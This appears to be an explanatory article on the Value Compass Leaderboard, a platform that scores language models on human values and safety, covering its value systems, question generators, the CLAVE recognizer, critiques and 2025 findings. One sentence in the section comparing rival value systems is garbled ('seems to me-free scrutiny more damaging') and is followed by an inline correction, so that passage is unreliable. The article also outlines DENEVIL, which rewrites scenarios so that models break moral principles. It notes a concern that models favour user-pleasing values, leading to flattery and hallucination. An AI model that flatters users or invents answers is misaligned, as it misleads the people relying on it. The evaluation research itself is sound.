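# The Value Compass Leaderboard: how it measures the values of language models and what it found

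## Why the platform was built and the four value systems it uses

The Value Compass Leaderboard is a public website that scores large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on the human values their answers express and on how safely they answer. Researchers at Microsoft Research Asia built it with colleagues at Fudan, Tsinghua and Renmin universities in China and at the University of Chicago and William & Mary in the United States. Jing Yao, Xiaoyuan Yi and their co-authors first described it in a preprint in January 2025. By June they had revised the paper and renamed the platform Value Compass Benchmarks. The revised paper, *Value Compass Benchmarks* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025), covers 33 models and 27 value dimensions, which are individual values such as Benevolence or Fairness. The team presented it that July in Vienna at ACL, a leading conference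 on computational linguistics.

The renaming is easy to miss. Yi, in the talk *Value Compass Leaderboard* (2025), still used the old name in April, and the project's own page, *Value Compass Benchmarks*, has the new name in its heading and the old one in its abstract. Both refer to the same platform, Value Compass for short. (The similarly named framework that Shen, Knearem and colleagues present in *ValueCompass*, a comparison of five models with 112 people from seven countries, is a different project.)

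Value Compass is also the name of the wider Microsoft project that produced the platform. Microsoft's *Societal AI* traces the project to an October 2022 workshop where computer scientists met psychologists, sociologists and legal scholars. Microsoft's *Value Compass* page lists the project's three questions: what values AI has, what values it should adopt, and how to align it with values that differ between cultures and change over time. The platform is an attempt to measure the values AI already has.

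### What was wrong with the earlier tests

Yao and colleagues use a definition of values from psychology, in which a value is a general goal that motivates behaviour across many situations. For example, valuing security highly may help explain why someone keeps a dull job, buys insurance and votes for a party that promises order. This generality appeals to people who test AI. A test for toxic language measures little else, but a reliable measurement of a model's values might give some indication of how it will behave in situations that nobody thought to test.

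Yao and colleagues found three faults in existing tests. Most covered only particular safety risks, such as bias and toxicity. Most were also static benchmarks, whose questions stay the same after release. Published questions leak into the training text of later models, and even without leaks, models improve until nearly all of them score close to the maximum (a ceiling effect) and the test no longer separates them. Finally, the tests usually produced a single score, even though people and cultures rank values differently and a model that suits one user may suit another badly.

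Yao and colleagues also object to discriminative evaluation, in which a model judges or picks an answer in a questionnaire or multiple-choice item. They argue that this measures whether the model knows the approved answer, not whether it acts on it. Value Compass uses generative evaluation, in which the model writes a free answer to a realistic scenario and the tester then identifies the values in that answer. One system writes and revises the questions, and another analyzes the answers. Each model receives a conformity score on each value dimension, which is the average degree to which its answers express or respect that value. This score is unrelated to Conformity, one of the values on the list.

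### The four value systems

Any such score needs a list of values to score against. Yao and colleagues use four lists, which they call value systems. Two come from psychology and two were made for AI.

Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, supplied the first. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, identifies ten values that people in all cultures recognise, each with its own underlying motivation. They fall into four groups:

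- **Openness to change:** Self-Direction (independent thought and action) and Stimulation (excitement, novelty and challenge).
- **Self-enhancement:** Achievement (personal success by social standards) and Power (status, and control over people and resources).
- **Conservation:** Security (safety and stability), Tradition (respect for inherited customs and religion) and Conformity (restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social norms).
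- **Self-transcendence:** Benevolence (the welfare of people one deals with often) and Universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature).

The tenth value, Hedonism, or pleasure for oneself, sits between openness to change and self-enhancement. Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values opposite. In *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later divided the circle into 19 values, but the platform keeps the original ten. Others in the field also use the ten. For example, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) places language models and respondents to the World Values Survey in the same ten-dimensional space.

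The second system is Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed to explain why people's moral judgments differ. It is narrower than Schwartz's theory because it deals only with morality. It traces moral judgment to five innate foundations. Care comes from mammals' attachment to their young, Fairness from the exchange of favours, Loyalty from life in tribes and shifting coalitions, Authority from primate hierarchies, and Sanctity from disgust at contamination. Each foundation is paired with an opposite, such as Care with Harm and Fairness with Cheating.

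Yao and colleagues go beyond the psychologists' lists because people and models differ in how they think, so human values may not fully apply to AI. Some items on those lists do look odd when applied to software. For example, it isn't obvious what sensuous gratification or bodily purity would mean for a language model.

The third system is therefore one that researchers derived from the models themselves. Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human Norms*, started from the lexical hypothesis, an old idea in personality research which holds that the traits that matter most in a group end up as single words in its language. They took more than 30 models, ran them under various settings (such as the one that controls how random the output is), and treated each combination as a separate respondent, 525 in all. They then prompted the respondents to list their values. The answers contained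 43,884 words, which reduced to 197 distinct value terms. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding items that tend to occur together, sorted the terms into clusters. A second step regrouped the words by similarity of meaning, and GPT-4 gave the clusters names. Three dimensions came out, each with two parts:

- **Competence:** Self-Competent (accuracy, knowledge) and User-Oriented (helpful, informative).
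- **Character:** Social (friendliness, empathy) and Idealistic (altruism, freedom).
- **Integrity:** Professional (confidentiality, explainability) and Ethical (justice, lack of bias).

Yao and colleagues call this the "LLMs' Unique Value System", which may overstate how unique it is. When Biedma and colleagues repeated the procedure on models trained only to predict text, before any training as assistants, they got 564 distinct terms and four dimensions that resemble Schwartz's groups. So the list's distinctive features seem to come from the later training, and may partly describe how companies teach their assistants to talk about themselves. The platform also chose a system that some of its own team helped develop, since Yi, Maosong Sun and Xing Xie co-wrote both papers.

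The fourth system is a list of harms, which Yao and colleagues included because reducing risk matters so much once people use a model in earnest. They took it from Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), who in *SALAD-Bench* sort harmful content into 6 domains, 16 tasks and 66 categories. The domains are:

- **Representation and toxicity harms:** toxic, unfair or adult content.
- **Misinformation harms:** false beliefs and misconceptions.
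- **Information and safety harms:** leaks of private data, and dangerous information.
- **Malicious use:** fraud, illegal activity, security threats, defamation and influence campaigns.
- **Human autonomy and integrity harms:** manipulation and violations of personal property.
- **Socioeconomic harms:** risky financial practices, questionable trade and labour issues.

Ten basic values, five moral foundations, the six parts of the models' own system and six domains of harm make up the 27 dimensions.

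### A rival list

At the same ACL conference, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* that a different value system describes models better than Schwartz's. They criticized the system from Biedma and colleagues even more harshly.

Ye and colleagues, most of them at Peking University, also worked from words, but they did not ask models directly what they value. They gathered existing text written by language models, used other models to pick out the value-laden statements and name the values behind them, and cut the list to 123. They then measured all 123 values in 693 test subjects, made by pairing each of 33 models with each of 21 prompts. Most of the prompts steer a model towards particular values. Principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis, gave five factors: Social Responsibility,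 Risk-Taking, Rule-Following, Self-Competence and Rationality.

In a test of how well each proposed structure reproduces the measured correlations, where 1 is a perfect fit, the five factors scored 0.68, Schwartz's four broad groups 0.56 and his ten values 0.23. Researchers usually want at least 0.90, so none of the three fits well, and Schwartz's lists did slightly better than the five factors on another index, RMSEA, which measures error. Ye and colleagues also used each system to predict which of two models was safer. Predictions from the five factors were right 87% of the time, compared with 81% for the four groups and 74% for the ten values, but these figures have margins of 9 to 16 points, so their ranges overlap. The comparison also slightly favored the five factors, because Ye and colleagues derived them from one half of their measurements and tested them on the other half, whereas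 Schwartz's values entered only through an automatic matching of word meanings. The results give reason to doubt that the ten values describe how models' answers vary, but they are weaker evidence that these five factors are the right replacement.

The criticism of Biedma and colleagues seems to me-free scrutiny more damaging.

*Correction: the sentence above is garbled and should read "The criticism of Biedma and colleagues is more damaging."*

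Asking a model directly for its values invites the answers that sound best, as it does with people. Ye and colleagues found nothing in the resulting word list that matched Achievement, Self-Direction or Hedonism. They also questioned the assumption that words which appear together in an answer represent related values. When they sorted the words under Schwartz's headings and computed the correlations in the same way, Universalism and Benevolence had a slightly negative correlation (−0.10), even though they are neighbours on his circle.

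### From many scores to one ranking

Within a value system, the platform combines a model's scores into a weighted sum:

$$S = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_K s_K$$

Here $s_k$ is the conformity score on dimension $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. Every weight is 1 by default, which gives the same ranking as a plain average. Users can change the weights, for example by setting one to 0 to exclude that dimension.

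A user's choice of weights can reverse the ranking of two models even when their scores stay the same. Suppose model A scores 80 on Universalism, 50 on Conformity and 60 on Stimulation, while model B scores 65, 75 and 45. With equal weights, A leads by 190 to 185. If a user excludes Stimulation because it doesn't matter to them, B leads by 140 to 130.

Yao and colleagues also mention other ways to combine scores, taken from welfare economics. A Rawlsian rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, ranks models by their lowest score. A Bernoulli-Nash rule multiplies the scores, so one very low score greatly lowers the result. If we add a model C with scores of 95, 95 and 10, it wins on the sum, with 200, but comes last under both of the other rules.

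A high total on the safety taxonomy means fewer harmful answers, but a high total on Schwartz's values is harder to interpret. Schwartz (2022) writes that people everywhere experience conflict between openness to change and conservation, and between self-transcendence and self-enhancement, and he gives power against universalism as a specific case. A model that gains ten points on Power and loses ten on Universalism keeps the same total, although most people would say it had changed for the worse. If it gains ten points on Power without losing any elsewhere, it moves up the ranking.

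The total score seems to partly measure how strongly a model expresses values of any kind. In its findings report, Value Compass suggests that some models give off fewer value signals, which leads to "flatter profiles and lower overall scores". A bland model can thus rank below an opinionated one without having worse values. Another explanation it offers is that high scorers are better aligned with what benefits people. The total alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

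Ye and colleagues report that Yao and Yi, in an earlier method of training models towards Schwartz's ten values, set a target of 1 for Achievement, Security, Conformity, Benevolence and Universalism, and a target of 0 for the other five, including Power. The platform instead gives all ten the same weight by default. A user can set the weight of Power to 0, but that only removes it from the total, without penalising models that score high on it.

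## How the platform writes its questions and scores the answers

A conformity score is an average over a model's answers, so it depends on which questions the testers asked and how they interpreted the answers. Value Compass automates both writing the questions and scoring the answers.

### Writing the questions

Very general questions tend to get the same answer from every model. In an example from Yao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-Turbo were asked whether the government should invest in better firefighting equipment, and both said yes for much the same reasons. The platform therefore uses a language model, called the question generator, to write new questions meant to bring out the models' values and show how they differ.

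A single formula defines what a good question should do. In the published paper, Yao and colleagues credit the generator to AdAEM, a method that several of them also described separately. The generator $q_\theta(x)$ produces questions $x$, and the team adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q_\theta(x)}\Big\{(1-\alpha)\,D\big[p_1(v|x),\dots,p_M(v|x)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_v\,\mathbb{E}_{p\sim P}\,I_p(v,y|x)\Big\}$$

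The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, $P$ is the set of $M$ models under test, $v$ stands for the values and $y$ for a model's answer.

The part with $D$ rewards differences between the models' value profiles. A model's value profile is how its answers to a question spread their emphasis over the values. Suppose one model puts 90% of its emphasis on Self-Direction and 10% on Conformity, and another does the reverse. Their Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the distance between distributions, is 0.53 bits. If both models had the same 90–10 split, the divergence would be 0.

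The same measure works for more than two models. Suppose five models advise someone on whether to leave a steady job to travel, and each puts all its emphasis on either Security or Stimulation. If all five favour Security, the divergence is 0 bits, so the question does not distinguish between them. A 4–1 split gives 0.72 bits and a 3–2 split gives 0.97.

Models can show a high divergence without holding different values. If five models each answered once by coin toss, the divergence would still average 0.83 bits per question. Testers can guard against this by asking each question several times, since only a real difference should persist.

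The $I$ term rewards mutual information between value and answer, which is how much the answer reveals about the value. This keeps the generator from writing neutral questions. A question about the boiling point of water, for example, would score low because a correct reply reveals almost nothing about anyone's values.

The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, balances two goals for the questions: bringing out values and making the models' answers differ. If $\alpha$ were 1, the generator would optimize only for bringing out values. Yao and colleagues expect that each answer would then express as many values as possible, so the models' profiles would look alike and the divergence would fall. If $\alpha$ were 0, the generator would optimize only for disagreement, and nothing would keep the questions rich in values. The best questions are a compromise that leads models to reveal values that differ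 from one model to another.

The team can do the maximisation by giving a strong language model examples in its prompt or by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on suitable data. When a company releases or updates a model, the team adds it to the set and reruns the procedure to get new questions. Yao and colleagues promise to publish the questions from every round except the newest, so that outsiders can check old rounds while current questions stay out of training data.

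For the prompting route, the Value Compass paper cites *DENEVIL* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2023), which looks for everyday situations in which a model breaks a moral principle, such as a rule against discriminating by nationality. Its algorithm alternates between two steps. First, the model writes several continuations of a scenario that violate the principle, and the algorithm keeps those that a separate classifier rates as the clearest violations. The algorithm then rewrites the scenario so that the same model would be likely to produce those continuations without being asked to. After three rounds, the scenario still reads like the opening of an ordinary story, but it tends to lead the model to violate the principle. *DENEVIL* produced 2,397 scenarios for 522 principles this way.

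### What GETA takes from adaptive exams

For the fine-tuning route, the team cites GETA, which Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2025) present in *Raising the Bar*. GETA adapts computerised adaptive testing, a method from human exams in which a candidate who answers correctly gets a harder question next and one who fails gets an easier one. Such exams rest on item response theory, which models the chance of a correct answer. In GETA, "correct" means in line with human values:

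$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c(a-b)}}$$

Here $a$ is the examinee's ability (for GETA, its value conformity), $b$ is the question's difficulty, and $c$ is how sharply the question distinguishes stronger from weaker examinees. When ability equals difficulty, the examinee has a 50% chance of success. With $c = 2$, the chance is 88% for an examinee one unit above the difficulty and 12% for an examinee one unit below it. For a given $c$, a question is most informative when its difficulty matches the examinee's ability, because the result is then hardest to predict.

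GETA writes new questions, whereas an ordinary adaptive exam picks them from a fixed bank, which can leak or become too easy. Jiang and colleagues first trained it on 15,000 existing questions about bias, ethics and toxicity, then ran ten rounds of testing on eight models. In each round, the generator writes questions at the difficulty that suits each model's current estimate, and all the models answer them. GETA then works out the questions' actual difficulty. It uses those close to the intended difficulty to update the estimates and those far from it to train the generator.

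The choice of test method can reverse a model's ranking. A fixed test ranked Llama-2-7B last of the eight models on social bias, while GETA ranked it first. Jiang and colleagues defend GETA's result with a closer look at the responses, which found bias in 40% of Llama-2-7B's, compared with 81% of the larger Llama-2-70B's.

They also checked how well GETA's scores agreed with outside safety leaderboards and with the models' results on unseen questions. Agreement averaged 0.875 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell to 0.859 when they replaced the generator with a fixed bank of questions, and to 0.488 when they kept the generator but used a simpler statistical method to estimate ability and difficulty. These figures are rough because they cover only eight models, but they suggest that the agreement depends more on GETA's statistical method than on its new questions.

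### The trouble with choosing questions for disagreement

Item response theory puts models on a shared scale, where a model that passes hard questions can get a higher estimate than one that passes the same number of easy questions. Value Compass's conformity score is a plain average that does not adjust for how hard the questions are.

As a result, the platform enlarges differences between models. Suppose models A and B each answer 1,000 ordinary questions. Both express Tradition on 465 of them, only A does on another 35, and only B does on another 65. A scores 50% and B scores 53%. If the testers keep only the 100 questions on which the models disagree, A scores 35% and B scores 65%. The gap grows from 3 points to 30, although neither model has changed.

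Exam writers similarly drop questions that every candidate gets right, because those questions can't help rank anyone. Yao and colleagues add that their questions don't overfit to one model, because they optimise over several models at once and include some randomness. This is a fair answer to the concern that the test favours or punishes a particular model, but the selection still enlarges the gaps between models. A gap of 30 points on the platform may correspond to a much smaller one in everyday use. The order of the models is more reliable, and in the example above B stays ahead of A, but even the order could change if the selection picks up noise or favours topics on which one model is unusual.

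Comparing scores over time is harder still. If a model scores 70 on one round's questions and its successor scores 60 on the next round's, the drop could come from a difference between the models or from harder questions. Testing every model again on each new set makes comparisons fair within a round, but not between rounds. Exam boards correct for this by repeating some questions from one year to the next, or by using a statistical model such as the one in GETA. Without such a correction, a change in a conformity score between rounds is weak evidence that a model's values have changed.

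### From an answer to a score

Yao and colleagues illustrate the scoring with an introverted user who is anxious about presenting a project to meet their manager's request. One reply encourages the user to practise, breathe and believe that they can do it. The platform must then determine how this reply reflects a value such as Achievement.

It does so with a value recognizer called CLAVE. Yao, Yi and Xie (2024), in *CLAVE*, split the job between a large language model, which copes well with varied wording, and a small one, which is easier to train on human judgments about what a value means. The reply goes through three steps:

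1. The large model reduces it to a short, general statement called a value concept. Here the concept is encouraging people to succeed.
2. CLAVE looks for similar concepts in a list that the large model drew up earlier from answers with human labels. If it finds a close match, it uses the concept from the list. Otherwise it keeps the new one.
3. The small model takes the definition of Achievement and the concept, and labels the reply as adhering to the value, opposing it or unrelated to it.

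The large model's interpretation of the reply is therefore crucial. In the July 2024 preprint, Yao and colleagues gave the small model only the definition and the concepts, so it could not detect a concept that misrepresented the reply. The later conference version also gives the small model the reply. The platform paper, like the preprint, describes identifying values from the concepts.

The platform then averages the results. In the published platform paper, the conformity score of model $i$ on value $v$ is

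$$s_i^v \approx \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[P_F(v\mid x,y)\big]$$

where $P_F(v\mid x,y)$ is the probability, according to the recognizer $F$, that answer $y$ to question $x$ reflects the value. If four answers get probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 for Achievement, the score is 0.6, or 60 out of 100. The formula has no separate term for opposition. An answer that argues against Achievement and one that has nothing to do with it may therefore both simply count as low.

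### How often the labels are right

Yao and colleagues tested CLAVE on ValEval, their collection of more than 13,000 labelled examples. The table gives the percentage of labels that the best version of CLAVE got right, with the combined result of three crowdworkers in brackets. The edited texts include paraphrases and texts with small changes that reverse the correct label.

| Value system | Similar to training data | Edited texts | New scenarios |
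|---|---|---|---|
| Social risks (two labels) | 88 (86) | 84 (86) | 89 (89) |
| Schwartz's values (three labels) | 75 (60) | 75 (69) | 82 (89) |
| Moral foundations (three labels) | 68 (86) | 51 (83) | 35 (49) |

CLAVE does about as well as people on social risks. On Schwartz's values, it is right about three times in four, which is better than the crowdworkers on two of the three sets. It also does better than a large model that simply follows instructions, which scored 54% on the material similar to the training data.

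CLAVE does poorly on moral foundations. It labels 35% of new scenarios correctly, while random guessing among the three labels would get 33%. Those scenarios may be unusually difficult, since crowdworkers reached only 49%. Difficulty is a less likely explanation for CLAVE's 51% on the edited texts, because people got 83% of them right. The scores on Care, Fairness, Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity are thus based on much less accurate labels than the safety scores are. ValEval doesn't cover the value system that Biedma and colleagues derived from the models themselves, so there is no comparable figure for that system's six dimensions. ValEval is also mostly in English.

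The effect of 75% accuracy on the scores depends on the kind of mistakes. Random mistakes mainly make differences between models harder to see. Mistakes that push scores in one direction are worse, because adding more answers doesn't remove their effect.

Language models do seem to make mistakes of this sort with Schwartz's values. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each value, and asked which value each text expressed most clearly. Over the 20 model runs in the main analysis, the models put the right value first 68% of the time and in their top three 89% of the time. They misread Universalism as Benevolence in 30% of cases, but made the reverse mistake in only 3%. They tended to read texts about fairness to everyone as texts about kindness to particular people. If these were their only errors, the models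 would label a set of texts split equally between the two values as about 37% Universalism and 63% Benevolence.

Such errors also distort the results for broad categories of values. Chetvergov and colleagues found that the models' labels overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0. The errors varied greatly in size between models. One model labeled 80% of the Universalism texts as Benevolence, while the best model in the study labeled 86% of all texts correctly. A platform's results could therefore change if its operators switched recognizers.

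The study didn't test CLAVE, which has some advantages over the models it did test. Those models were given only the names of the values and had to pick a main one, whereas CLAVE uses definitions, learns from human labels and judges each value separately, so a single answer can count towards both Universalism and Benevolence. Some of the confusion also comes from the values themselves, since two human annotators chose the same value for only 62% of the texts. Still, an overall accuracy figure can't show a lean of this kind. If CLAVE has one, comparing two models on Universalism would be safer than concluding that one model favours Benevolence over Universalism.

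### The team's own tests

Yao and colleagues tested the case for generative evaluation on Llama-2-70B-Chat and GPT-3.5-Turbo, using moral foundations. Both models scored very high when they judged whether actions were acceptable or filled in a questionnaire, but much lower when they responded freely to scenarios. They conclude that the models can identify what people approve of but don't reliably act accordingly.

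Duan and colleagues had found much the same in 2023 with four models, including Llama-2-70B-Chat and ChatGPT. On their scenarios, conformity was about 22 out of 100 for Llama-2-70B-Chat and 30 for ChatGPT. But they had optimised those scenarios to bring out violations, and nobody had done the same to the questionnaires. ChatGPT's violations rose with extra rounds of refinement before levelling off, so its score depended partly on how many rounds the testers ran. The gap between questionnaire and scenario scores therefore reflects both the free-answer format and the more provocative questions. A cleaner test would use the same situations in both formats.

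The classifier behind those figures is another reason to doubt them. It had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 90 out of 100 on Duan and colleagues' own validation data. But in Yao and colleagues' CLAVE experiments, the DENEVIL evaluator got only 45% of the moral-foundation labels right. That task had three labels, which may account for some of the drop.

The platform team also compared fixed and evolving questions on o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini-2.0-Pro and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using Schwartz's values. The four models scored nearly the same on the fixed test but clearly differently on the evolving questions. Yao and colleagues regard the similar scores as a fault of the fixed test, partly because DeepSeek-R1 comes from China and Gemini from the United States. However, the models may really respond alike to most ordinary questions. The generator is designed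 to find questions on which models differ, so a wider spread shows that it works, but not that the spread reflects how the models usually behave. The team repeated each evaluation five times, which guards against chance variation but not this problem.

The paper also offers worked examples as support. When asked to compare experiential learning with traditional teaching, o3-mini favoured creativity and DeepSeek-R1 favoured structure, in line with their scores on Self-Direction and Conformity. This is weak evidence, because the scores come from answers to questions of this type.

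In the revised preprint, Yao and colleagues also report a user study in which 15 people, 11 of them AI researchers, tried the platform and rated it on nine statements. The participants generally found it useful and more informative than safety benchmarks. Its usability score was 81.5 out of 100, which the team describes as higher than 90% of applications. The published version has 20 participants and the same usability score. These ratings show how useful and clear people found the platform but not whether its scores are valid, because participants had no independent way of knowing what a model values.

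## What the platform reported about 33 models in 2025

The 33 models include OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0, the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-Max, and open models from Meta's Llama 3 and Microsoft's Phi-3 families. Newer models have since replaced them, so the early 2025 results in the Value Compass findings report are a poor guide to choosing a model now.

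### Schwartz's values

The models ranked Schwartz's ten values in broadly the same order, which the platform's team compares to the order found among people. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) found that people ranked the values in much the same order across samples from 13 nations, schoolteachers in 56 nations and students in 54.

| Priority | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
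| High | Benevolence, Self-Direction, Universalism | Universalism, Benevolence, Security, Self-Direction |
| Middle | Security, Conformity, Achievement, Hedonism | Achievement, Conformity, Tradition |
| Low | Power, Tradition, Stimulation | Stimulation, Hedonism, Power |

Seven of the ten values fall in the same group in both columns. The models rank Security and Tradition higher than people do, and Hedonism lower. If we treat the values within each group as tied, the rank correlation between the two orders is about 0.79. In the human samples, 83% had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the shared human order, so by this rough measure the models are slightly unusual compared with those samples. The differences might come from training assistants to be cautious and respectful, or just from the topics of the questions.

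*Do LLMs Have Values?*, which put survey items to 106 models in 625 scenarios, reports a very different order. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all ranked Stimulation first, while the platform's models ranked it near the bottom. However, the study also ranks Power second for people, and Schwartz and Bardi found Power among the least important values almost everywhere. The study therefore seems to convert answers into Schwartz's values differently than he did, which makes its order for models hard to compare with the platform's.

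The platform's team also noted some exceptions to the shared order. o3-mini scored higher on Self-Direction and Stimulation, Qwen-Max emphasised Universalism and Benevolence, and DeepSeek-V3 had a distinctive preference for Conformity.

Some models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct, scored low on several values at once. The team attributes this to the models being worse at understanding and expressing values. If so, a low score doesn't show that a model has different priorities. Suppose one model scores 80 on Universalism and 50 on Power, while another scores 50 and 20. Both score 30 points higher on Universalism than on Power, but the second expresses less of each.

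Researchers who compare people's values often correct for this by subtracting each person's average rating from all of their ratings. The platform's default ranking can't use that correction because it orders the models by their average, which the correction removes. The Schwartz profiles are therefore more informative than the Schwartz ranking.

### Moral foundations and safety

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first on moral foundations with a score of 68.36 and did well on all five. The team credits the model's extensive safety training. Models from OpenAI, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek tended to score poorly on Fairness and Sanctity, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was relatively weak on Loyalty and Authority.

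These weak spots deserve little weight because CLAVE often mislabels moral foundations. The team also treats a high score as good performance. That makes sense for Care, but many people don't consider Authority or Sanctity very important, so a low score on those two could be a fault or just a different moral outlook.

Most of the advanced models scored very well on the safety taxonomy, often above 90. They did best at avoiding harms to human autonomy and leaks of private or dangerous information. They did worst on toxic or unfair content and on misinformation, perhaps because these categories are harder to define. For example, the taxonomy counts adult content as harmful, although the team notes that it may be appropriate in sex education.

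The team describes the platform as self-evolving, but its safety questions are static. The team argues that static questions overestimate safety, since models score above 90 on them while the best model scores only 68.36 on the evolving moral questions. But the two tests differ in subject as well as method, so we can't conclude from this gap that static questions are too easy. A fairer comparison would give the same models static and evolving questions about the same harms, as Jiang and colleagues did with GETA.

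The team also notes that Phi-3-Medium scored higher on safety than o3-mini, which is stronger on complex tasks. This is weak evidence of a fault in the test, because a less capable model can be safer, for example by refusing more requests. The clustering of scores above 90 is better evidence of a ceiling effect.

### The values derived from the models themselves

The advanced models scored fairly high on every dimension of the value system that Biedma and colleagues derived from models' outputs. They scored higher on User-Oriented than on Self-Competent, on Social than on Idealistic, and on Ethical than on Professional. DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini were among the top performers.

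The team interprets this pattern as a preference for values that serve the user, and warns that it could lead to flattery and hallucination (made-up answers). The idea is plausible, since a model trained to seem helpful may give an answer when it should admit ignorance. But these scores measure neither flattery nor hallucination. The explanation also fits some pairs less well than others, since Ethical covers justice and lack of bias, which have little to do with pleasing anyone. Researchers could test the idea by checking whether the models with the widest gap between User-Oriented and Self-Competent also flatter users and invent facts most often.

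To support the ranking, the team says users widely regard DeepSeek and o1 as reliable and friendly. But users may also like a model because it flatters them, so their approval doesn't show whether a high score is a good sign.

### Comparisons between groups of models

Proprietary and open models did about equally well on the safety taxonomy, but proprietary models did much better on moral foundations. The team concludes that models need further alignment training after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The comparison can't establish this, because proprietary and open models also differ in size, budget and training data. A model with "instruct" in its name may also have had more than instruction tuning. Meta, for example, trained its Llama 3 Instruct models on human preferences as well as instructions.

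Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, had no clear advantage in safety. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat o1, o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on both the safety taxonomy and moral foundations. The most useful comparison is between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model. R1 did not consistently do better, which suggests that reasoning training alone does little for safety.

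Reasoning models expressed values slightly more strongly. The team suggests that these models are better at putting values into words. *Do LLMs Have Values?* suggests that reasoning also changes the balance between values. When models reasoned step by step, their scores rose most on Hedonism (by 0.056) and Achievement (by 0.047), and fell slightly on Power (by 0.014).

Models from the same family had similar profiles. For example, GPT-4o resembled the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet resembled Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team attributes this to shared training data and methods. That is likely, but a shared writing style could also lead the value recognizer to label their answers alike. The similarity may not hold across generations, since *Do LLMs Have Values?* found that successive releases in a family had different profiles. Scores for GPT-4o are therefore weak evidence about its successors.

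### Which countries the models resemble

The platform also compares models with national cultures. Yao and colleagues took countries' scores on Schwartz's values from the European Social Survey and the World Values Survey, two large studies of public attitudes, and correlated them with the models' scores. The usual measure, Pearson's correlation, is

$$r=\frac{\sum_k (s_k-\bar s)(c_k-\bar c)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (s_k-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (c_k-\bar c)^2}}$$

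Here $s_k$ is the model's score on value $k$, $c_k$ is the country's score, and $\bar s$ and $\bar c$ are their averages over all the values. A correlation of 1 means the two profiles have the same shape.

In a simplified case with four values, a model scores 80 on Benevolence, 70 on Security, 50 on Tradition and 40 on Power. People in country F rate these values 5, 4, 3 and 2, while those in country G rate them 5, 4, 2 and 3. The model's correlation is 0.99 with F and 0.85 with G, so it counts as closer to F. A blander model with scores of 60, 55, 45 and 40 gets the same correlations, so blandness doesn't count against a model here, as it can in the Schwartz ranking.

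Most models' values were closest to those of France, the UK and the US, followed by those of China. This was also true of models made in China. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-Max did not match Chinese values significantly better than other models did.

The differences behind this result may be small. Most countries rank values in much the same order, so a model that follows that order will correlate well with nearly every country. The platform also covers only a few cultures, so countries outside that group can't appear as the closest match.

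A model can also be closest to France and still be far from it. *Do LLMs Have Values?* measured distances between whole distributions of answers and found that most models were further from their nearest country than any two human national groups were from each other (at most 0.484). The doubts about how that study converts answers into values apply to these distances too, but a correlation alone can't rule out such a gap.

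A more serious problem is that the platform compares different kinds of evidence. The national scores come from questionnaires, while the models' scores come from free answers. Yao and colleagues themselves reject questionnaires as a test of models. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that used both methods on the same models and found a median rank correlation of only 0.04 between the resulting value profiles. If the method matters that much, it may account for part of the gap between a model and a country.

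The team attributes the Western lean to training data in which Western text dominates and much of the non-English text is translated from English. This explanation is conjecture, because the team didn't test it by training models on different mixtures of text.

### Other measurements of cultural and political lean

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) made a more even comparison in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* by giving models and people the same questionnaires. They tested ten Chinese and ten American models, including several that the platform covers, on a moral foundations questionnaire and on 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. On both, the models resembled American respondents more than Chinese ones. On the survey questions, the average gap between their similarity to Americans and their similarity to Chinese respondents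 was 0.30, and it was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models. Asking in Chinese or telling a model that it was Chinese made little difference.

On the moral questionnaire, the gap came mainly from Care, which models and Americans rated much higher than Chinese respondents did. On the survey, models and Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than Chinese respondents were, and less accepting of corporal punishment. These results support the platform's finding with a different method, although they concern stated opinions. Haslett and colleagues say they can only speculate about the causes. They mention English training text, the use of American models' output to train Chinese ones, and training for harmlessness, which may favour a high rating for Care.

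Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, reached the opposite conclusion. They asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with statements from an online debate site, and scored the answers on Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, which include acceptance of unequal power. Each pair followed the pattern of its home country. However, the comparison used only the statements on which the two pairs disagreed, which enlarges the contrast.

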